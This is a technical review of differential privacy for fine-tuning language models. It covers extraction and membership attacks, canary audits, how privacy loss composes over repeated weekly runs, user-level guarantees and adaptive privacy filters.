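One reason is that the theory covers a far stronger attacker, who sees the noisy gradient at every step. If all fifty copies push the weights in the same known direction, this attacker can add up the gradients along that direction over the whole run until the copies' effect stands out from the noise. An attacker who can only prompt the finished model doesn't see the gradients, and succeeds only if the run has made the right digits likely enough to appear in the answer.

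The attacks were also fairly simple, and Noor and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts or more samples might reveal more. To look for fainter traces, they ranked each planted secret against others the model had never seen. On their scale, a random ranking averages about 1.44. In the runs tuned for accuracy, the private models scored between 1.47 and 1.65, and the ordinary ones between 2.5 and 9.0. The small excess in the private models could be slight memorisation. But it hardly changed between ε = 3 and ε = 8, so the planted secrets may have been a little easier to predict from the start.

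The main experiment is also too small to rule out occasional extraction. Only 960 of its 9,600 attempts targeted secrets with fifty copies. If those attempts were independent, a true extraction rate of up to about 0.3% would still be consistent with no successes. But they came from only 12 training runs, so they may not be independent. A procedure that leaked badly in one run out of twenty would still produce 12 runs in a row without a leak more than half the time.

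### The same ε, very different models

Testing one private snapshot does not make it safe to rely on its ε for later ones, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Empirical Privacy Variance*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails and Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors, varying the batch size, number of steps and learning rate. For each combination, they adjusted the noise to reach the same (ε, δ). They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting unseen text.

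The models that remained still differed greatly in what they had memorised. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for only a few. Random seeds mattered much less than the settings. The spread grew with model size, dataset size and ε.

ε limits how much a fine-tuning run could leak at any learning rate, but how much it does leak depends on the rate the firm picks. Changing the rate doesn't change ε, because multiplying a noisy gradient by a fixed number is post-processing. For example, a run with a learning rate of zero would memorise none of the private data, yet it would have the same ε as an otherwise identical run with a higher rate.

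Hu and colleagues found that larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were each associated with more memorisation. Developers often raise these settings to improve a private model, so tuning for accuracy tends to reduce the model's protection in practice. So passing a test at ε = 8 does not show that a run with other settings is safe, even at the stricter ε = 4.

The 80% figure is consistent with the guarantee. Each fact in that dataset appeared in at least four paraphrased versions, which count as separate examples under the guarantee, so the ε for a whole fact was at least 32. An author's genre is also much easier to guess than a random number. The training program also shuffled the data, whereas the stated ε was calculated for random sampling, so the true ε may have been higher.

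### Familiar data and guessable names

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning methods and kinds of data. They mainly used Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data are public. Some of the fine-tuning texts came from the pretraining data or the same sources, while others were chat dialogues or German Wikipedia articles, which are less like the pretraining data.

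To detect training texts, the attack compares the fine-tuned model with a second model trained in the same way on other texts. The table shows the results at ε = 8. Each score is the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains extra vectors that act like a prompt.

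| Method | Data like the pretraining data | Unlike the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All weights | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data closer to the pretraining data are at greater risk, but the averages support this only weakly. The effect reverses when only the last layer is trained, and the chat dialogues alone averaged 0.78, the same as the data closer to pretraining. It made almost no difference whether a text had been in the pretraining data or only came from the same source. For a firm choosing a fine-tuning method, it is more useful to know that LoRA had fairly low scores on both kinds of data. The attacker's resources mattered more than the kind of data or the method. When the attacker compared the fine-tuned model with the original Pythia instead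 of a specially trained model, the average score fell to between 0.51 and 0.55.

Some of the strongest attack's reported scores are also higher than the privacy guarantee should allow. They reach 0.80 at ε = 0.1, where no attack should average above about 0.55. Perhaps the training texts differed from the unseen ones in some way besides being used for training, or the training did not achieve the stated ε. Either problem could also have inflated the scores at ε = 8.

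They report that LoRA and last-layer training resisted their extraction attacks with and without differential privacy. They give conflicting accounts of prefix tuning, describing it as both the most and the least vulnerable method.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) extracted personal data from a model after private fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task that did not require the model to output anyone's name. They then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first character. On average, the model completed 46 names after ordinary fine-tuning and 27 after private fine-tuning at ε = 6.

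However, the original model, which had never seen the summaries, completed 25. In all three cases, the completions contained only about 14 different names. The names that remained after private training may therefore be ones any model that can generate German could guess from the context and a first letter. In terms of the extraction bound, κ was high. With an 8-billion-weight model, private fine-tuning gave 50 completions, ordinary fine-tuning gave 48, and the original model gave 83.

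If the support assistant completes a customer's surname, the firm should make the same comparison by checking whether the model could already do so before fine-tuning. The firm does not need this check for a random ten-digit code.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

Privacy auditing uses canaries to estimate how much of the permitted ε a run has actually used, which counts like these do not measure. In its basic form, an auditor trains a model many times, with a canary in the data for half of the runs, and tries to tell from each model whether the canary was there. Suppose the auditor answers "present" for 60% of the runs with the canary and 5% of those without it. The definition of differential privacy requires 0.60 ≤ e^ε × 0.05 + δ, so if δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 12, or about 2.5.

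A careful auditor uses confidence limits instead of the raw rates, so the number of runs caps the ε he can show. Even if he gets no false positives in 1,000 runs without the canary, the true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. His lower bound on ε then cannot exceed about 5.8, however badly the model leaks. Showing that ε is at least 8 would take about 9,000 such runs.

Training a large language model many times for an audit is impractical. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues showed how to get a valid bound from a single run by planting many canaries and guessing which were included. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that the resulting bounds are loose, and conclude that audits that are both accurate and computationally efficient are still far off for DP-SGD, even with a strong attacker.

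An audit can show that a firm's claimed ε is false by finding a lower bound above it. Annamalai and colleagues describe many faulty implementations that researchers have found. A lower bound below the claimed ε cannot prove the claim true, because a better attack might raise the bound.

For image classifiers, the best audits now come close to the proved ε. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) obtained a lower bound on ε of 6.7 from a single run with a proved ε of 8, where two earlier methods gave 4.7 and 3.3. Their auditor saw the noisy gradient at every step and planted artificial gradients as canaries instead of ordinary pictures. The calculation also assumes that the canaries' scores follow normal distributions. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits have come within 30% of the proved ε under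 several assumptions about the attacker, including some in which the attacker sees only the final model. Since a suitable attack can come close to the proved ε of DP-SGD, that figure is not just a result of cautious mathematics.

The gap is much larger for language models. In Noor and colleagues' main experiment, a membership attack on the private models scored between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than guessing. An audit based on that attack would give a lower bound of zero on ε, compared with the proved value of 5. If Marek and colleagues' average score of 0.78 is sound, it implies an ε of at least 1.3, compared with the proved value of 8.

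Part of this gap comes from the choice of canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write imitation Enron emails at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. These emails were odd enough to stand out but close enough to normal language for LoRA to learn them. Such canaries contain no private data, so a firm can inspect them freely and repeat them in the training data to test what happens to a secret that occurs in several tickets.

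Mitchell and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with almost no noise (σ = 1/256) and planted each canary once. The proved guarantee had μ of about 13,000, or 572 on the milder assumption that each example was used five times in training. Both guarantees are worthless, since an attacker can tell almost everything at μ = 3. But audits with real emails, random tokens and other established types of canary all measured μ below 1.35, the level the researchers consider worrying. Only some of the new canaries gave a μ above that level.

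An auditor who planted only realistic secrets, as Noor and colleagues did, would therefore have approved a run with no meaningful guarantee. The proved limit was also at least eighty times the measured leakage, even on the milder assumption, because this method cannot report μ above 7.17 with 3,000 planted canaries and 3,000 others. Nobody knows how much of this gap is real protection and how much is due to weak attacks. Work on image models suggests that better canaries could narrow it. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), canaries optimised by computer gave lower bounds several times higher than earlier ones, although the improvement was less consistent at ε = 1.

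An audit can also give a low figure because the training method removes the canaries. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that discards unusual examples, and proved that it leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. When they tested it on image classifiers, standard audits gave lower bounds on ε near zero, and the classifiers lost almost no accuracy. The experiments do not show whether the filtered method is much safer than its proved ε suggests or the audits miss the leakage that remains.

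## What happens to the budget when the same or overlapping data are used again?

All of these tests examined models after a single private run. The firm in the running example fine-tunes its support assistant every week, and the ticket with the ten-digit recovery code may stay in the training data for months. Each run that uses the ticket gives an attacker more noisy information about it. The composition rules limit how much the runs can reveal together, and the extraction bound converts that limit into a maximum chance that the attacker learns the code.

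### Runs add up as training steps do

A private run is already a composition of many noisy steps, so a second run on the same tickets adds more steps. With the same noise and sampling rate, two runs of 200 steps have the same proved privacy guarantee as one run of 400.

In the earlier example of a million tickets, one epoch of 200 steps gave ε = 0.59 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and 100 epochs gave ε = 4.62. A firm that trained for one epoch a week on the same tickets, and released a snapshot each time, would reach ε = 4.62 after 100 weeks. The 99 intermediate snapshots do not increase ε, because the calculation already allows for an attacker who sees the noisy gradient from every step. Adding up the 100 weekly values of ε would give 59, at δ = 10⁻⁴.

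The total privacy loss doesn't depend on where each run starts, because composition allows a run to use earlier outputs and DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights. The composition theorem of Dong and colleagues gives the same total whether the firm continues from the last snapshot, goes back to the base model or averages several old snapshots.

Going back to the base model does not necessarily make the ticket safer. The new snapshot inherits nothing from earlier runs, but an attacker may have kept the earlier snapshots and can compare them with the new one, which was also trained on the ticket.

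### A year of weekly updates

Che and colleagues extend their extraction bound to several models released together. An attacker who questions k snapshots and compares their answers is a single attacker against one larger mechanism, whose trade-off function comes from the composition theorem. His baseline κ stays the same, because snapshots trained without the ticket tell him nothing about a random code, however many he has. If every run satisfies μ-GDP, the squares of the μ values add, so after k equal runs his chance of extracting the code is at most

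Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ√k).

The table shows this for the recovery code, with κ = 10⁻¹⁰, one guess, and weekly runs that each have μ = 1 and include the ticket once. For the detection column, the attacker is assumed to accept a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Weekly runs | Total μ | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Detection ceiling | Extraction ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 37% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
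| 16 | 4 | 24 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 36 | 6 | 43 | 99.99% | 36% |
| 52 | 7.2 | 56 | over 99.99% | 80% |

An extraction ceiling of 80% doesn't mean that extraction is likely after a year. It means that the theorem no longer rules it out.

Protection against detection runs out much sooner than protection against extraction. After 16 runs, an attacker might detect the ticket 95% of the time, but his chance of learning the code is still below 1%. Dong and colleagues consider a guarantee with μ of 6 or more to provide almost no protection, and by then the extraction ceiling stays low only because ten random digits are hard to guess. A four-digit PIN is easier to guess, so its ceiling is 4% after four runs and 61% after sixteen.

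Solving the formula for k shows how many runs a firm can afford if it tolerates an extraction risk of τ:

k ≤ ((Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(κ))/μ)².

For the recovery code with μ = 1, the limit is 16 runs at a tolerated risk of 1% and two runs at one in a million. Halving μ quadruples the unrounded limits, which then round down to 65 and 10 runs.

The total ε grows faster than the total μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the total ε is roughly kμ²/2 + 4μ√k. The square-root term dominates in the first months, but the linear term makes up nearly half of the total by week 52.

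A firm that had recorded only (ε, δ) = (4.4, 10⁻⁵) for each run could prove much less. Basic composition gives an extraction ceiling of about 0.4% after four runs and about a third after five. From the sixth run onwards the ceiling exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. The optimal composition theorem hardly helps, because the worst mechanism consistent with six such pairs still allows extraction about 93% of the time. If the firm had recorded μ, the ceiling after six runs would be about one in 22,000.

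Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use basic composition in *RewardDS*. They fine-tune two small models on the same private question-and-answer data, one to generate synthetic examples and the other to score them. Each run has a guarantee of (8, 10⁻⁵), so they report a total of (16, 2 × 10⁻⁵). The second run also uses answers that the first model wrote, which adaptive composition allows. The reported total is valid but probably loose. If both runs were close to Gaussian, the total would be about ε = 12 at the same δ.

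### How far to trust the Gaussian formula

Treating DP-SGD as exactly Gaussian is an approximation. For the million tickets, it underestimated ε by more than a third for one epoch but only slightly for 100 epochs.

The extraction bound relies on the far tail of the curve, where the approximation is weakest. At a false-positive rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the error term of the central limit theorem may be far larger than the ceiling, even for thousands of steps. The ceilings in the table are therefore exact for runs that satisfy 1-GDP but only estimates for DP-SGD.

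A numerical accountant avoids the problem. The firm can enter every step of every run that used the ticket and obtain the smallest valid δ for each ε. Dong and colleagues prove that this complete list of pairs carries the same information as the trade-off function. The attacker's chance of extraction is then at most the smallest value of

e^ε·κ + δ(ε)

over all ε. In the Gaussian case with 16 runs, the best choice is ε ≈ 17.4 with δ ≈ 0.5%, which gives the 0.9% in the table. The pair that a firm would normally report, (24, 10⁻⁵), would not exclude certain extraction. The choice of δ that suits a report is thus a poor one for calculating extraction risk after many runs.

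A weekly μ of 1 is also high for a large dataset, since all 100 epochs on the million tickets have a μ of only about 0.93. One epoch a week on those tickets would have μ ≈ 0.09, and a year of such runs would bring the total to about 0.67. The Gaussian estimate of the extraction ceiling would then be 6 × 10⁻⁹. A firm with fewer tickets would use each one in a larger share of its batches, so its weekly μ would be higher for the same batch size, noise and number of steps.

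### Tickets that drop out of the training data

So far every run has used the ticket, but companies often train only on recent data. Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, describe a typical system that trains a model daily or weekly on data from a recent period, such as the past month's logs. Training daily on the past month's logs would use each record about 30 times.

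If a run leaves the ticket out, the ticket can affect the new snapshot only through earlier snapshots, whose privacy loss is already counted. For this ticket, the run itself has the trade-off function of perfect privacy, 1 − α. Dong and colleagues show that composing any mechanism with such a run leaves the mechanism's trade-off function unchanged. A ticket's total μ is therefore the square root of the sum of μ² over only the runs that used it.

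Guerra-Balboa and colleagues illustrate the corresponding rule for pure differential privacy with ambulances. Each ambulance works with at most three hospitals, and the authorities publish a noisy count of the ambulances available to each hospital. Adding one ambulance changes at most three counts, however many hospitals there are, so if each count has a privacy loss of ε, the total is 3ε. Parallel composition doesn't apply because the same ambulance can appear in several counts, but adding up ε for every hospital would greatly overstate the loss. The same bound holds when later mechanisms use earlier outputs, as they do in weekly fine-tuning.

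Suppose the firm trains each week on the past 12 weeks of tickets. Each ticket then enters 12 runs, so its total μ never exceeds √12 times the μ of a single run, however long the updates continue. If each run has μ = 1, the total is about 3.5, which corresponds to ε ≈ 20 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and an extraction ceiling of 0.19%. Without the 12-week limit, the ceiling would reach 80% after a year.

This result holds only if the firm chooses tickets by date. If it used the latest 100,000 tickets, adding one ticket would push another out, so each run's data with and without the added ticket would differ in two records. The μ of each run could then double. If it did, a ticket that still stayed in the data for 12 weeks would have a total μ of 6.9, and the extraction ceiling would rise from 0.19% to 71%.

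The total also depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. Suppose the guarantee covers replacing one ticket with another, and the replacement may have a different date. Swapping a ticket from January for one from July changes 12 runs at the start of the year and 12 in the summer, so the total becomes μ√24. The firm can avoid this by treating the dates as fixed and protecting only the text, or by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ by the addition or removal of one ticket.

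Reusing even a few tickets in every run can weaken the guarantee that the firm can state for the whole dataset. Suppose the firm keeps 500 clear tickets in every run so that the assistant doesn't lose old skills. After a year these tickets have a total μ of 7.2, while ordinary ones have at most 3.5. A single figure covering all tickets must be 7.2. To report the lower figure for ordinary tickets, the firm would need to report the 500 separately or choose its permanent examples from text that isn't private.

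Lécuyer and colleagues built this kind of account into Sage, a training platform for companies that release many models from a growing stream of data. Sage divides the stream into blocks, such as one day's data, and counts each model's privacy loss only against the blocks it used. New blocks start with no privacy loss, and Sage stops using a block when the block's total loss reaches a fixed limit. The company can therefore keep releasing models under one overall guarantee, as long as new data arrive fast enough.

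### Customers who keep writing

Sage's daily blocks protect single events, such as one message or one click. Lécuyer and colleagues consider protection for all of a user's data more meaningful but much harder to maintain on a continuing stream, as the 12-week window illustrates.

If the privacy unit is a customer, every run that uses any of her tickets counts towards her total. A customer who writes only once is in 12 runs, just like her ticket. If a customer writes at least every 12 weeks, new tickets replace the ones that expire, so every run includes something from her and her total grows as μ√k for as long as she remains a customer. Here μ is the user-level figure for one run, which covers all her tickets in that run.

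If every run uses the same μ, the firm must set it to 1/√n to hold a customer's total at 1 over n runs. That is 0.14 for one year of runs and 0.06 for five. As the number of runs grows without limit, the allowed μ approaches zero, so no fixed positive μ can hold the total at 1 indefinitely.

In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) object on these grounds to any indefinite collection of data from the same people. They criticise Apple for adding up the privacy loss only within a single day, and Google for adding it up only while a person's value stays the same. In both cases the later data describe the same person, so treating them as someone else's understates that person's total loss. They argue that to keep the total at ε, each of n collections would need a guarantee of ε/n, which would soon make the data useless.

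The objection to resetting the account also applies to a firm that gives a ticket-level guarantee and describes it as protection for customers. The ε/n rule is too pessimistic for Gaussian noise, since a year of weekly runs multiplies μ by about 7.2, not 52. But μ still grows with each run, so a fixed budget eventually runs out.

Sage can also put all of a user's data in one block. The firm's supply of fresh privacy budget would then depend on new customers instead of new tickets. Sage would eventually stop using the blocks of long-standing customers, so the assistant could learn only from newer ones.

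The right unit of privacy depends on what the firm wants to protect. A ticket-level guarantee with a retention limit protects a random code that occurs in one ticket. But a customer's illness may come up in dozens of tickets over several years, each revealing a little, and a ticket-level guarantee only weakly limits what they reveal together.

### Four copies in one run or sixteen runs

Even a random code can occur in more than one ticket. Group privacy covers copies within a run and composition covers repeated runs, but the total budget grows faster with copies than with runs. Four copies in one run raise the total to 4μ, while one copy in each of four runs raises it only to 2μ. At one copy per run, it takes sixteen runs to reach 4μ.

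The difference comes from the noise. Four copies in one run can make the signal four times as strong while the noise stays the same. Four separate runs also add up to four times the signal, but each run adds fresh noise, so the standard deviation of the total noise doubles.

Both rules fit into one formula. If the code occurs in cᵢ tickets in run i, and every run has a ticket-level μ, the total is at most

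μ·√(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_k²).

The next table applies this formula with μ = 1.

| Tickets containing the code | Runs that use each ticket | Total μ | Extraction ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 3.5 | 0.19% |
| Two, at least 12 weeks apart | 12 | 4.9 | 7% |
| Two, six weeks apart | 12 | 6.0 | 36% |
| Two, in the same week | 12 | 6.9 | 71% |
| Four, in the same week | 1 | 4.0 | 0.9% |

The privacy loss depends heavily on the time between copies. Two tickets written in the same week appear together in all 12 runs, so each run has a privacy loss of 2μ. If the customer repeats the code at least 12 weeks later, no run contains both copies. Removing duplicates within each week's training data therefore matters more than finding an old copy that has already left the window.

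Copies are easy to overlook when the privacy unit is a stretch of text. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, divided their fine-tuning data into 512-token sequences and protected each sequence. In a long support conversation, every reply may quote the earlier messages, so a code that the customer typed once could appear in several sequences. Under a sequence-level guarantee, each of those sequences counts as a separate copy of the code.

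The rule for copies is a worst case, and Dong and colleagues show that it can't be improved in general. For some measures of leakage, though, an exact calculation gives a lower figure than multiplying ε by the number of copies. Che and colleagues calculated the maximum counterfactual memorisation for a text with several copies. With pure differential privacy, ε = 1 and two copies, the maximum is 0.63, whereas doubling ε would give 0.76. They confirmed the exact values in a simulation that released noisy counts of a canary planted up to six times.

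Measured extraction from language models has been far below these upper bounds. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, attackers recovered nothing from differentially private models even when a secret occurred 50 times in one run. By the formula above, 50 copies in one run have the same worst-case privacy loss as one copy in each of 2,500 runs, or 48 years of weekly updates. The two cases may still leak differently in practice, because an attacker with thousands of snapshots can look for a small change that persists across them, while the attackers in the experiment had only one.

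Measured leakage in that experiment hardly differed between ε = 3, 5 and 8, so a firm that runs the same test on each new snapshot may see no sign in the results that its total ε has risen from 3 to 8.

### Secrets in other people's tickets

Counting only a customer's own tickets isn't enough if other people write about her. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice tells Bob she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the training program assigns each email only to its sender, this one belongs to Alice. A user-level guarantee then protects everything Alice wrote, but it doesn't cover everything others wrote to Bob about his surgery.

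They compare three ways to define neighbouring datasets when one example may belong to several people:

- In example-level privacy, the datasets differ in the text of one email. This gives little protection to facts that run through many of a person's emails, such as religion or politics.
- In fixed-graph privacy, the datasets may differ in the text of every email that one person sent or received. The record of who wrote to whom stays the same in both.
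- In node privacy, one dataset lacks a person and all of that person's emails, so the guarantee also hides who wrote to whom.

Node privacy is the strongest definition, but current methods for it are too slow to train even a modest language model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use fixed-graph privacy. Before training, their program selects a set of emails in which no person appears more than a chosen number of times. It does this without reading the text, so under fixed-graph privacy the selection uses none of the privacy budget. DP-SGD then adds enough noise to cover the permitted number of emails per person.

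In their small example of four people and five emails, Bob is the sender or a recipient of four emails, so with a limit of two emails per person, the program can keep only three of the five. Finding the largest permitted set is trivial when each email belongs to one person, but NP-hard when emails belong to several people, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A simple greedy method, which goes through the emails and keeps each one that doesn't break the limit, did about as well as more elaborate versions in most of their experiments. However, it tends to keep emails with few recipients, so the selected data can misrepresent the whole.

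In the support example, a ticket might belong to the customer who opened it, a relative who shares the account and the employee who answered it. One employee may have answered thousands of tickets, so if the firm includes employees, a limit of ten tickets per person would exclude almost all the data. If the firm leaves employees out, its guarantee doesn't protect what the tickets reveal about them.

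By the earlier rules, if each run has a ticket-level μ and uses at most c tickets involving any one person, that person's total after k runs is at most cμ√k. A ticket counts towards the total of everyone to whom the firm assigned it, so the relative's total can keep growing even if she has never written to the firm.

This method works only for people the firm can identify from its records. If a stranger's ticket mentions the customer's recovery code, that ticket would belong to the stranger alone, so the firm has to count it as another copy of the code under the ticket-level guarantee.

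### Later training that costs nothing

Once the recovery-code ticket has left the training data, later fine-tuning adds nothing to its total. Each later run starts from an earlier snapshot and uses other data, so it is post-processing for this ticket. If the firm used every ticket in exactly one run, each ticket's total would stay at μ even though the assistant kept changing every week.

This holds even if the later run isn't private. Ordinary fine-tuning on public manuals or next month's tickets leaves the original ticket's guarantee intact, although next month's tickets then have no protection. Wang and colleagues rely on the same property in *RewardDS*. After the two private runs, a server generates synthetic examples, filters them, rewrites them over several rounds and trains a larger model on the results. None of these steps uses the private data again, so the total stays at (16, 2 ×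 10⁻⁵).

The exemption ends if the old text reappears in new data. If an employee copies the customer's old message into a new ticket, that ticket also contains the code, and every run that uses the ticket adds to the total for that code.

Post-processing, or further training that doesn't use the private data, uses none of the privacy budget but can still make an existing leak easier to find. Che and colleagues prove that it never raises the success of the best possible attack but can greatly raise the success of one fixed prompt. In their example, a model reveals a secret only after a hidden phrase. A fixed procedure that never sees the training data reads the model's output after that phrase, then changes the model to give the same answer to an ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt's success rises from chance to certainty. An attacker who knew the phrase could already have extracted the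 secret, so the privacy guarantee is no weaker than before.

A firm that tests its assistant with a fixed list of prompts could therefore see extraction increase after a week in which it used no old tickets. The leak would have come from an earlier run and would already be covered by that run's ceiling, so the increase wouldn't show that the new run had used any of the old tickets' privacy budget.

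### Deleting a ticket gives no refund

If the customer asks the firm to delete her ticket after five weekly runs, the firm can leave it out of every later run, and the ticket's total stays at μ√5. With μ = 1, this caps the chance of extraction at about 0.002%, compared with 0.19% after 12 runs. Early deletion therefore helps, but it can't bring the total back to zero.

Anyone who saved the weights or answers of the five existing snapshots still has whatever information those reveal. The composition theorem covers everything released so far, and each run adds a positive amount to the sum of squares, so the firm cannot reduce that sum by changing the next snapshot.

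The privacy loss from earlier training also still counts after a model has forgotten a ticket. After months of training on other tickets, the newest snapshot may no longer give the recovery code an unusually high probability. The firm might also retrain from the base model without the ticket, leaving no trace of it in the new snapshot. Either change can protect the customer from someone who sees only the new snapshot, but neither changes what an attacker can learn from the old ones. If the firm resets the ticket's total to zero and later uses the ticket again, its account will understate the joint privacy loss.

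## Does the account still hold when each run is planned in the light of the last?

The totals so far assume that the firm fixed the noise and length of every run before the first one began. In practice, teams usually test the current snapshot of the support assistant before deciding whether to train again, for how long and with how much noise. Those decisions therefore depend on the tickets used to train the snapshot.

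The standard composition theorems don't cover such decisions. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, call this an "important and generally overlooked caveat". A firm that keeps training until the assistant passes a test can't state any finite ε in advance, because nothing limits the number of runs.

### Stopping at the worst moment

Rogers and colleagues prove that basic composition remains valid when it is applied after training ends to the parameters actually used. It adds up worst cases, so it holds for every sequence of results. Advanced composition fails when applied this way because it relies on positive and negative privacy losses nearly cancelling, and an analyst who watches the results can stop at a moment when they haven't.

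In their proof, an analyst repeats a coin-toss question like the password survey, adds up the privacy loss of the answers, and stops as soon as the total exceeds what advanced composition would allow for that many questions. The total is very unlikely to exceed this limit at any one point fixed in advance, but much more likely to exceed it at some point. The same problem arises in repeated statistical testing, where a researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data gets a false positive about 19% of the time.

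Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter checks each mechanism before it runs and stops the process before the total privacy loss can exceed a preset budget. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and instead gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at every point where the analyst might stop.

An odometer is harder to build than a filter. A filter only has to keep the total below one fixed level, whereas an odometer's bound starts low and rises with each run, so the total has more chances to cross it. Rogers and colleagues built a filter that matches advanced composition up to a constant factor, and proved that no odometer can always match it that closely. The difference is small in practice: for a million tickets and δ = 10⁻⁶, the odometer's extra factor is about 9%, ignoring constants.

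### A filter for weekly runs

The simplest practical filter uses zCDP, whose ρ values add. It comes from Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, and works like this for a total budget B:

```
spent ← 0
repeat:
    the team studies the snapshots so far and proposes a run with loss ρ
    if spent + ρ ≤ B:
        spent ← spent + ρ
        carry out the run and release the snapshot
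    otherwise:
        reject the run (the team may propose a smaller one)
```

The total then satisfies zCDP with ρ = B, as if the team had fixed every run beforehand. *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, 2021) proves this by working backwards from the last run. For each t, that run multiplies the average of e^(tZ) by at most e^(t(t+1)ρ), where ρ is its own loss. The filter keeps this ρ within the budget left by the earlier runs, so replacing ρ with the whole remainder gives a bound that doesn't depend on the last run. Repeating this step for each earlier run leaves a bound of e^(t(t+1)B).

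Suppose the firm sets B = 1, which converts to ε ≈ 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under the conversion formula. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose also that every training step uses all the tickets instead of a random sample. A run of T steps with noise σ then has ρ = T/(2σ²).

| Proposal | Steps | σ | ρ | Total if accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 160 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Accept |
| Week 2, longer because answers on refunds are poor | 320 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Accept |
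| Week 3, with less noise | 100 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | Reject |
| Week 3, shortened | 60 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Accept |
| Week 4 | 80 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Accept |

The rejected proposal uses no budget, because the filter looks only at parameters that the team chose from released snapshots.

These runs are exactly Gaussian, so the firm can also state the total as μ = √2, or ε ≈ 6.6 at the same δ. The chance of extracting the ten-digit code in one guess is then at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

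A firm that records only (ε, δ) for each run can use the filter from *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023). The filter converts each ε to ρ = ε²/2, adds up the ρ and δ values separately, and stops before either total exceeds its limit. Its bound matches the sharper form of advanced composition, including the constants. For the 100 cautious survey replies with ε = 0.1 each, it needs a budget of ε = 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the same as for a plan fixed in advance, while the 2016 filter needs about 8.0.

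Feldman and Zrnic had already achieved this for pure differential privacy. Whitehouse and colleagues extended it to mechanisms with a positive δ, and also built odometers that match advanced composition at one chosen moment or come close to it at all times. But their filter can't make up for missing records. A run with μ = 1 has ρ = 0.5, but if the firm recorded only the run's reported ε of 4.4, the conversion gives ρ = 9.7.

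### Random sampling and early stopping

DP-SGD with random sampling needs the Rényi version of the filter, which applies the same rule to the r values at one order α. The firm can choose one order beforehand or track several. If it tracks several, Feldman and Zrnic's filter allows a run only if every order has enough budget left, while Lécuyer's allows it if at least one does.

The proof of Lécuyer's more generous rule has a gap. The theorem for a single Rényi order requires that order to stay within budget on every sequence of snapshots, but the order with budget left can differ from one sequence to another. Dividing δ equally among the orders closes the gap. With 20 orders, this adds about 0.33 to ε at order 10.

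Lécuyer builds an odometer from many filters with increasing budgets. Its reading is the smallest budget that the training has not yet exceeded, after allowing for the number of filters. A team can therefore stop a fine-tuning run early and report a lower ε than it planned. In a separate test on small colour photographs, he used a filter to adapt the noise and batch size during training, which raised accuracy by more than 2.5% for the same total privacy loss.

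### Charging each ticket its own loss

The filter above calculates each record's privacy loss as if its gradient reached the clipping norm C at every step, but many gradients are shorter. Feldman and Zrnic track the loss separately for each record, using the norm of its own clipped gradient. When the next step would take a record over its privacy budget, their filter leaves that record out and continues with the rest.

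In the four-week example, a ticket whose gradient always had length C/2 would use a quarter as much of its privacy budget at each step as one whose gradient had length C. It would end the month at ρ = 0.25 and could stay in training four times as long. The ticket with the recovery code probably has a long gradient, so it would use up its budget sooner. Every ticket still has the guarantee ρ = 1, and no ticket drops out earlier than under the ordinary rule.

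The privacy loss counted against a ticket must depend only on that ticket and the earlier outputs. If it also depended on the other tickets, adding the customer's ticket could change which other tickets the filter drops. Her ticket could then influence the model even after the filter had dropped it.

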